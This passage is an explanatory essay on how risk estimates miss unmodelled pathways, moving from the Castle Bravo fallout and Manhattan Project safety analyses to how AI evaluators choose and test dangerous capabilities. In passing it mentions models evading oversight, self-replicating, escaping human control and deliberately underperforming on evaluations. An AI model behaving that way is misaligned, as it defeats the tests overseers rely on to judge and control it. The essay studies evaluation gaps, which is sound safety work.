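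A margin protects only against errors in the quantity it adjusts, so more caution about particle size could not have corrected a mistake about where the particles came from. A large enough margin on the width of the source would have worked, but the forecasters would have had to multiply their figure by nearly seven, and they had no reason to do that while they believed the widest part of the cloud was harmless.

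Months before Bravo, a Navy laboratory scaled up the fallout from a Nevada test and found no danger to the inhabited atolls. But Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who had studied fallout in Nevada, said afterwards that this kind of scaling would have shown the atolls to be in danger. The Nevada test was a poor guide in any case, because the explosion was more than 10,000 times smaller than Bravo and took place over dry desert soil.

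Even after the test, experts disagreed about where in the cloud the debris had started. An Air Force reconstruction put 80 per cent of the radioactivity in the stem, while the Navy laboratory attributed about 90 per cent of the fallout to the head. A third reconstruction, by the RAND Corporation, fell between them. All three fitted the readings from the islands reasonably well, because nobody had measured the fallout over most of the sea. Two months later, after the Yankee test, scientists sampled the water over a large area and found a broad pattern like the one in the Navy's reconstruction. Aircraft that flew through similar clouds in 1956 found radiation 5 to 10 times as strong in the head as in the stem.

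### What happened on the atolls

On Rongelap, the schoolteacher Billiet Edmond let his class out at 11.30 that morning, and they watched a powder settle on the trees and turn the leaves white. The Americans had given the islanders no instructions about fallout. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative and told people not to drink the water.

Twenty-eight American servicemen ran a weather station on Rongerik, the next atoll to the east. At 2.50 p.m. their radiation detector went off the top of its scale. Officers on the command ship heard about an hour later but doubted the reading, because instruments of that type often broke down and a tracking aircraft that was supposed to pass near Rongerik had just reported clean air. The aircraft had changed its route and never went near the atoll. This was the second time the task force had been reassured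 by a measurement made in the wrong place. Officers ordered two more survey flights that evening, but the messages sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

The table gives the doses from external radiation that Kunkle and Ristvet report, in roentgens, the unit of exposure then in use. The task force's normal limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens, and radiation sickness starts at about 100. The figure for Ailuk is an estimated lifetime total.

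| Place | People | Dose in roentgens | Date of evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongerik | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | about 400 | 13 | none |

Many of the people from Rongelap felt sick. Over the following weeks their hair fell out, their blood counts dropped, and burns appeared where fallout had touched their skin. Thirty years later, doctors could feel lumps in the thyroid glands of 37 per cent of the Rongelap people they examined, compared with about 6 per cent of people from other atolls. According to a National Cancer Institute estimate cited by the National Security Archive, fallout from all the American tests might account for as much as 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae.

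Doctors advised that the Rongelap people should receive no more radiation for at least 12 years, but the authorities took them home after three years, when radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal level.

The Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon was about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the area that the United States had closed to shipping. The task force's search aircraft had not spotted it. All 23 crew members were exposed to the fallout, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. He had received many transfusions because of his exposure, and American doctors thought that an infection from them, rather than the radiation itself, had probably killed him.

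### Was the yield or the wind to blame?

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its predicted yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the bomb's yield. Their main example is Union, a later Castle test that yielded 6.9 megatons, close to Bravo's forecast. Ten minutes after the explosion, Union's cloud was 45 miles across and still growing. Every Castle test at Bikini left some contamination on Rongelap. Koon, with less than a hundredth of Bravo's yield, left more than Union.

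This is good evidence that fallout would have reached Rongelap, but it does not show how much. Someone who stayed on the island would eventually have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo and no more than 11 from any other shot in the series. The comparison is not fair, because most of the other shots exploded on barges in the lagoon and threw up less coral. If the dose had shrunk in proportion to the yield, a 6-megaton Bravo would have delivered about 72 roentgens, still 18 times the staff limit. The dose could have been lower, since the inhabited islands lay near the edge of the fallout in the best reconstruction and a smaller cloud might have mostly missed them.

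The forecast would probably still have failed if it had used the designers' upper limit for the yield. A more powerful bomb sends its cloud further into the stratosphere, and the forecasters ignored everything that went there.

Officials first blamed the weather. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted south of its predicted line. Wellerstein's anniversary article also gives a change in the wind as a cause. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this explanation, and so did the task force's weather officers, who complained at the time that Strauss had made them look bad. The important high-level winds were about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. At Rongelap's distance, that difference moves the fallout by about 20 miles, only half the shift needed to bring Rongelap Island into the danger zone.

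### Who was responsible?

A more serious charge is that the commanders fired knowing the wind was blowing towards people. The Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, writes that General Clarkson went ahead even though fallout was likely to drift over inhabited atolls. At the midnight briefing, the forecasters had downgraded the outlook for Bikini to unfavourable because weak low-altitude winds might blow east. The task force moved its smaller ships further out.

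But the officers also considered Rongelap specifically. According to *The Bravo Accident*, a chapter on the test, they expected debris to take 12 to 15 hours to reach the atoll and to have decayed to safe levels by then. Kunkle and Ristvet add that particles would have spent only an hour or two in the low winds before the trade winds carried them back west. Photographs that show the lower part of the cloud over Bikini support their account. The commanders misjudged the danger to the atolls, but the record does not suggest they thought fallout was likely there.

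Some Marshallese believe the exposure was deliberate. Tony deBrum, a Marshallese senator, said in 1994 that the Americans had planned their medical study of the islanders before the test, citing a programme dated November 1953 that lists it. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that staff attached the entry to the old document in April 1954, and they trace the study to a message sent four days after the explosion. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) also finds no real evidence of a deliberate exposure. The suspicion is still easy to understand, because the head of the health division at Los Alamos wrote that luck, good or bad, had given them "unusually good results on humans".

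Wellerstein is otherwise much harsher than the official historians. He calls the disaster "utterly avoidable" and blames hubris and incompetence. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for institutions involved in nuclear testing, and they are most combative when someone questions the commanders' good faith. But they do criticise some decisions, above all the decision to leave about 400 people on Ailuk. Two available ships could have carried everyone, and leaving on 4 March would have cut their lifetime dose to about a third.

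The strongest criticism of the planners is that they recognised before the test that fallout might reach inhabited islands, and accepted that risk on the islanders' behalf. Thomas Shipman, the Los Alamos health chief, warned in 1953 that nobody could ever be sure fallout would miss those islands. That December, Clarkson told the military's Pacific command that there was a remote possibility of it reaching them. The command declined to keep ships ready for an evacuation and turned down an offer of badges to record the islanders' exposure.

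Before the Mike test, planners moved the people of Ujelang because they did not know what the fallout would do. The planners of Bravo knew hardly any more, and the same precaution at Rongelap would have kept its people out of the fallout even though the forecast was wrong. Moving people does have its own risks. Rafts nearly overturned in the surf during the evacuation of Utirik, and the people of Bikini, who had left for the first tests in 1946, were still in exile.

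## How should a risk estimate allow for a pathway that nobody modelled?

The fallout forecasters at Bikini added several safety margins, but none for the chance that they had left out the dangerous part of the cloud. Ord and colleagues, whose 2008 paper cites Bravo, give a general method of allowing for such omissions. The method comes from probability theory, so it does not depend on whether lithium-7 explains the yield.

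### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What its authors have calculated is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Someone who has to decide whether to go ahead needs to include the case in which it is not:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The formula weights these two probabilities by how likely the argument is to be sound or flawed, respectively, then adds them.

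Ord and colleagues suppose that the report looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is also only one in a thousand. The chance of both a flaw and a catastrophe is then one in a million. The case in which the argument is sound adds about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

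More work on the original calculation would hardly change the total risk. If the calculated risk fell from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the authors have made a mistake. The same goes for a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, since its probability of zero holds only if its argument is correct.

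Allowing for a flaw in the calculation matters most when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are very high. If the calculated risk is 10 per cent, the allowance might raise it to 10.001 per cent, which would change nobody's decision. The stakes matter because an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths justifies far more analysis than the same extra chance of a house fire.

### How often are arguments flawed?

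Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate for the purpose. If each had a 99 per cent chance of being adequate, given that the ones before it were, the argument would have about a 97 per cent chance of being sound.

Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues think a reasonable guess is that people who assess risks make one mistake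 per thousand simple calculations.

Bad theories and models are harder to count, though history has plenty of them. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that humans had 48 chromosomes rather than 46. Ord and colleagues also use retractions as a rough guide to errors of every kind. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

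Small chances of error in the steps of a safety argument can add up. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One group used this to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake, more than a million times the yearly risk they had calculated.

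In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula must include both the probability of a flaw and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw.

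### An AI example with invented numbers

The same formula applies to a set of capability evaluations. Let A mean that the evaluators' list of threat models includes every important pathway to some serious harm, and assume for simplicity that they have made no other mistakes. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the tests imply a 0.1 per cent risk of the harm through the pathways on the list. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the list omits an important pathway, and that the total risk is 4 per cent if it does.

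- If the list is complete, the contribution is 95 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or 0.095 per cent.
- If the list is incomplete, the contribution is 5 per cent of 4 per cent, or 0.2 per cent.

The total is about 0.3 per cent, three times what the tests implied, and about two thirds of it comes from what nobody tested.

These numbers also affect where evaluators should put their effort. If better safeguards cut the risk through the listed pathways by nine tenths, the total would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Halving the chance of an omission would achieve about the same. Improving the safeguards might still be the better use of time, because evaluators know how to work on a pathway they have identified, while nobody knows exactly what it would take to halve the chance of having missed one.

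### Are the numbers only guesses?

The total risk in the AI example depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance of an omission, and a real evaluator would have little to base that figure on. The total would be about 0.14 per cent if the chance were 1 per cent, and nearly 0.9 per cent if it were 20 per cent. A critic could fairly say that the formula makes a guess look like a measurement.

Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that even crude ones can change how people should see a risk. They also work backwards, asking what the values would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptably safe. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, calculated as the probability of destroying the Earth multiplied by its 6.5 billion people. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is one in ten thousand, the chance of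 disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15 per cent. Anyone who wants to proceed then has to explain why it is that low.

An AI developer could do the same. With the invented numbers above, a developer who would accept a total risk of 0.2 per cent needs the chance of an omission to be below about 2.6 per cent. The calculation does not establish whether the chance is that low, but leaving out the second half of the formula amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

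When several teams have independently measured the same thing, statisticians can estimate hidden errors from how much the measurements disagree, instead of guessing. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compared two methods for doing this. One allows for each measurement being completely worthless, and the other for each being shifted from the true value or less precise than reported.

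Hatfield tried both methods on three measurements of how readily light turns into matter. Combining the measurements in the usual way gave a rate 2 to 11 per cent below the theoretical prediction, with 90 per cent confidence, which would be a major discovery. The first method widened the range to between about 0.25 and nearly 5 times the predicted value, and the second to roughly 0.4 to 2.5 times. Across the case studies, both methods raised the estimated probability of extreme results by several powers of ten, and their estimates usually agreed to within about a factor of ten.

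That is encouraging, but both methods work best with several independent measurements of one quantity. Evaluators of a new AI model usually have no such measurements of the overall risk. If several teams test the same model with similar threat models, their agreement is weak evidence about a pathway they all left out.

### Does the reasoning forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not block every activity, even though no argument is certain to be sound. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some way that nobody has thought of, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

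This reply works for pencils because people have no reason to suspect one choice more than the other. It is less reassuring about a new weapon or a very capable AI model, where they do have some reason. But that suspicion does not show that the cautious choice is always better. Withholding a model could also have bad consequences that nobody foresaw, for example if people needed it to defend themselves against something else.

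When a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, doubt about its argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. This answers another objection, that extra uncertainty could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues agree that the objection is true in general, but it does not hold when the calculated risk is this small.

They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the estimate about a hundredfold, from one in a billion to one in ten million.

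A second argument can lower the chance that a flaw invalidates a risk estimate, because it may hold even if the first fails. The analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes relied on three arguments. The first was that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged ones are harmless. The third was that if they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that they grow too slowly to matter. If two arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. In practice, arguments often share assumptions, so the real gain is smaller.

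### Completeness uncertainty

In a probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power station, engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out what else would have to fail, and estimate how often each sequence would happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about risk contributors that the assessment leaves out. It treats this separately from uncertainty about the values in the assessment and from uncertainty about which of several reasonable models to use.

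Some omissions are deliberate. A power station may have no earthquake assessment, or analysts may leave out a kind of failure because they believe its contribution is negligible. They can either add the missing part or do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the omitted part could not contribute much to the risk.

A third option is to limit the decision to what the assessment covers. If the assessment leaves out fire, for instance, the operator can restrict a proposed change so that it does not affect any equipment that protects against fire.

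By this standard, the stratospheric debris at Bikini was a known omission. In a bounding analysis, the forecasters would have had to assume that the debris came down early, which none of their measurements could rule out.

Analysts cannot bound an omission that nobody knows about, so for those the NRC relies on other methods, such as safety margins. Its guidance, issued in 2009 and revised in 2017, also recommends a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Posting someone to watch for fires, for example, makes sense if the fires would grow slowly, but this kind of monitoring is useless against a powerful electrical arc that does its damage at once.

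Two episodes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, show how bounding a risk and leaving spare capacity can help when there is a pathway that nobody modelled.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the ignition problem in 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion. Their main concern was nitrogen. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that heated the air next to them, and the reaction would spread.

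For that to happen, the hot air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. At such temperatures, electrons in the air lose energy by giving off radiation, which escapes easily. So the three men could compare the rate at which fusion would add energy with the rate at which radiation would remove it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size would allow, and that each reaction released as much energy as the most dangerous of the likely reactions. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains".

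At the worst temperature, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6. But the bombs then under consideration could not have heated enough air to that temperature, and the electrons would have lost further energy in a way the main comparison left out.

Because the physicists compared total gains with total losses, they did not need to get every reaction exactly right. A reaction they had overlooked would have been harmless if it produced energy no faster than their exaggerated figure. They also checked some alternatives, including reactions of hydrogen in clouds of steam from the oceans, and found them less dangerous.

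To set the bound, the physicists had to know of a quantity that any runaway reaction would affect, in this case the energy balance of the air. The losses also had to exceed the gains by enough that they would still be larger when the physicists deliberately exaggerated the gains. If the exaggerated gains had exceeded the losses, the physicists would have learned only that their assumptions were too crude to settle the question.

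Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the physicists' case convincing but notes that they asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Ord and colleagues make the related point that conservative assumptions are not enough by themselves. An assessment also has to withstand errors in its theory, model and calculations.

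Kent also stresses that the study gives no probability of disaster. In a later interview, published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent cannot see how anyone could have calculated such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested in 2000 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

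An upper limit on a risk is also easy to mistake for a guarantee. Kent gives the example of the Brookhaven collider. Its assessors put the risk below two in a hundred million over ten years, then wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Over that time the limit adds up to about one, so their calculation did not rule out almost certain destruction. They had no reason to think the true risk was near the limit, but the limit did not show that running the collider for that long would be safe.

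### The spare tubes at Hanford

The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the first large nuclear reactor. It made plutonium for bombs and started up on 26 September 1944. A reactor keeps running only if enough of the neutrons from each round of fission split more atoms. The B reactor's power began to fall within hours of reaching the intended level. The operators pulled the control rods all the way out, but by the next evening the reactor had stopped.

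*The Control Room*, a set of interviews published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation with people who were there, describes how the cause was found. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, plotted the fall in power and concluded that radioactive decay must be involved. The physicist John Wheeler worked out that fission was producing iodine, which decayed into a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again, but it then faded as before.

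Toffer (1989), in *Evolution of the Hanford Graphite Reactor Technology*, calls the xenon effect "an unexpected phenomenon". Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist at Hanford, recalled that an earlier reactor at Oak Ridge had misbehaved in a way that could have meant a neutron absorber was present, but nobody could prove it. According to *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a letter in Physics Today, the xenon had not been observable at the lower power levels of earlier reactors. A small test could therefore have missed a problem that grew with power.

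The reactor could overcome the xenon because DuPont had built it with room for more fuel. Fermi had reportedly said that 1,500 fuel tubes would be enough. George Graves, a DuPont engineer, wanted a reserve, and Greenewalt persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to pay for about 500 more. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, records that some scientists complained about the company's "excessive caution". The reactor ran steadily once workers had loaded the extra tubes.

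Graves did not foresee the xenon. By one Hanford veteran's account, Greenewalt's argument to Groves was about who would be blamed if the plant failed. The reserve worked because extra fuel supplies extra neutrons, which make up for those lost to an absorber of any kind.

The margin was nearly too small, however. The power levelled out at around 1,950 tubes, so the reactor needed about 450 of the 500 or so spares. If the absorber had been somewhat stronger, the spares would not have been enough, and people would now cite the reactor as an example of an inadequate margin.

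The extra tubes would not have helped if some unknown effect had sped up the reaction. To stop it, the operators had control rods, a separate set of safety rods and, as a last resort, a boron solution. The xenon problem was also relatively easy to recover from. It shut the reactor down over several hours, hurt nobody and left clear readings, and the physicists had time to work out what had happened before they added fuel.

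The engineers at Hanford could discover the problem and then use their reserve. The physicists who considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere needed a bound that held before the first test, because there would have been no second attempt. But neither group had to identify every pathway in advance, because each knew which quantity an unknown process would have to change to matter, and had some idea of how to leave a margin in that quantity. Ogle's blast margin at Bikini likewise covered a high yield whatever its cause. A margin on an AI model's test score protects people in the same way only if the ability nobody thought of would affect that score.

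## How do AI evaluators decide which capabilities to test?

Evaluators can leave a margin on a test score only after somebody has decided what to test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, divide the usual process for an existing model into four steps:

1. Work out how the model could cause harm. The result is the threat model.
2. Design proxy tasks, which are safe or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.
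3. Try to get the model to do them. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it can involve careful prompts, extra tools or further training.
4. If the model succeeds, act on the result, for instance by holding back its release.

If a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the developer assumes that it probably lacks the capability and is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out in their paper that developers seldom state or defend this assumption.

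### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, followed these steps. OpenAI took the threat model from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. The threat is that people might use an AI model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. To do that, the AI model would have to find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them.

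OpenAI sets two thresholds for a model's cyberattack capability. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale cyberattacks. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Models at either threshold need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

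OpenAI's evaluators would not let a model attack a real power grid, so they used proxy tasks. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several. The first was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws that are already public. Astra scored 100 per cent, but it might have read about those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

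Because both tests used known flaws and the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones, experts also had Astra look for flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

To elicit Astra's capabilities, the evaluators gave it the kind of access that OpenAI reserves for defensive security work, which is wider than ordinary users get. OpenAI's general rule is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals.

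On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model came out two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI left further details of its testing to Astra's system card, its report on the model's tests and behaviour.

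Even this finding required some judgement, because the threshold refers to many critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI generalised from a few difficult examples, which seems reasonable. If it was wrong, it delayed a release and added unnecessary safeguards, whereas the opposite mistake could have given attackers a dangerous model.

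A finding that a model lacks a capability can rest on automated tests alone. OpenAI runs these tests before a release, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing more. The group can ask for expert tests but does not have to. A model that does badly on a poor test may therefore not get the closer look that a surprisingly good result would likely prompt.

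### Which capabilities are on the lists?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI's list dates from April 2025, and the company was still using it when it assessed Astra. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 2026, and the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

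| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to make biological or chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Critical level, plus a lower one |
| Helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Critical level |
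| Speeding up or automating AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| Escaping or undermining human control | Under research, in several categories | Threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings | A lower level, for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Critical level, marked as exploratory |

All three companies set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, but they differ on everything else. A company may still address a risk for which it sets no threshold. Anthropic, for example, limits this policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and handles other misuse through separate rules. Even so, three well-informed groups looking at similar models disagree about which capabilities should have thresholds.

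OpenAI has the most explicit test for adding a capability. To become a tracked category, it must meet five criteria:

- There is an identifiable path by which the capability could cause severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
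- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

A capability that falls short can become a research category, which means that staff work on threat models and tests for it.

These criteria are a sensible way to ration effort, but the first two exclude any danger that people do not yet understand, because a capability cannot qualify until somebody has thought of a path to harm and found a way to measure progress along it. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research group in 2025 partly because outsiders cannot fully study their development without classified information. That restriction limits what evaluators can find out, but it does not reduce the danger.

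OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether in the same revision. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the remedy had to come from society as a whole. It continues to study persuasion and look for misuse outside the framework. A critic found this unconvincing and argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework needs to include persuasion. Google DeepMind's decision to set a critical level for manipulation, even a provisional one, suggests the critic had a point.

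Google DeepMind identifies "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. It reviews the framework at least once a year and can add or remove areas of risk. In April 2026 it added lower levels for significant but not severe harm. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this change an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

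At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. A public log records the changes. In October 2024, for instance, they added a threshold for AI research and demoted one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching the old replication threshold would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. After the change, reaching it would lead Anthropic to test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but not to apply them automatically, because the company no longer thought the original level was dangerous enough to require them.

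Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. For now its evaluators test only AI research, because it is easier to assess and is probably where models are strongest. Anthropic also argues that automated AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. That is a good reason to start with AI research, but it leaves the other fields untested, much as the wartime measurements of lithium covered only fairly slow neutrons. Anthropic states this gap openly, so readers can allow for it.

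Even a listed capability may lack good tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered the abilities most relevant to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight or self-replication. Developers also run their own tests, which may cover these abilities, but outsiders cannot learn about the abilities from the benchmarks in the analysis.

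### Three places where a pathway can be missed

This process can miss a dangerous capability if the capability is not on the list, the proxy task does not represent it, or elicitation is too weak. Barnett and Thiergart identify an assumption behind each step that must hold for a model's failure on a test to count as evidence of safety.

The assumption behind the list is that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, since evaluators would only have to think of everything an attacker could. That would still be hard if the attacker were a government. They think the assumption is much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, because the model might find ways of causing harm that no human has thought of. Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic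 risks can and cannot do*, gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and so recognises a biological threat that experts have missed.

A capability missing from the list of capabilities to test is the closest equivalent to a reaction left out of a yield calculation. The risk estimate does not include it, and testing the other capabilities more carefully will not reveal it.

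Evaluators who use the proxy task assume that a model that fails it could not succeed at the dangerous task either. This holds only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the proxy measures. A pupil who fails a long-division test could still split a restaurant bill with a calculator. A teacher who concludes otherwise has overlooked another way of reaching the answer. Evaluators who overlook another way of doing harm make the same kind of error as physicists who omit a reaction channel.

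Proxy tasks can also fail in a less serious way. If the test used ten-digit numbers and the bill had only three digits, the teacher would be measuring the right skill but setting the standard too high. That is a parameter error, which easier sums would correct. To classify a bad proxy, one has to know whether the model could do without the skill being tested or the test was too hard.

Weak elicitation is mostly a parameter error. Evaluators test for the capability with a suitable task, but the score is too low because they did not get the model's best work. Frye's first figure for lithium-7 was similarly too low, and colleagues corrected it within months. Evaluators can likewise repeat a test with better tools if they have reason to suspect the first result. A model may also underperform on purpose, which would make its score misleading even if the task and tools were good.

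The more narrowly evaluators define a capability, the more they can miss. A test of general skill at exploiting software should pick up progress that matters for many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has described. In that respect it resembles the energy balance physicists used to study whether a bomb could ignite the air. A test of one specific attack gives much less protection. But even a broad test of hacking would miss a danger that required no hacking.

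### Why a failed attempt sets no upper limit

When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. They learn much less when it fails, because it might succeed with different instructions, better software around it or further training.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* illustrates this with GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated model. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, it exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools and procedures. It exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a factor of at least 14.

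Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from material they encounter while working on a task. A model that has only some of the skills needed for an attack might learn the rest while attempting it, so evaluators cannot easily tell how far it is from succeeding. Further training can sometimes bring out hidden ability, but it requires examples of the task, and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that humans have not yet discovered.

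When a model fails a test for a capability, the failure is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger if the test was more likely to reveal the capability in a model that had it. Suppose evaluators think before testing that there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If the test would reveal the capability nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the chance from 30 to about 4 per cent. If the test would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. If no test addresses the capability, the chance stays at 30 per cent, however many other tests the model fails. The clean readings on the islands after Ivy Mike were uninformative for the same reason.

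These numbers are invented. Real evaluators rarely know how sensitive their tests are, and this is the main strength of Barnett and Thiergart's argument. They need to show only that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is good enough, not that elicitation is usually poor.

Their argument is weaker for misuse, as they acknowledge. To judge whether attackers could misuse a model, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at getting it to do harmful things, even if they don't find everything it can do. Developers can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training, and the means to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still fail, attackers with fewer advantages will probably fail too. Evaluators lose most of this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or if someone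 steals them. The comparison also doesn't apply to a model acting on its own, which might use its abilities better than any evaluator can.

### What evaluators have changed

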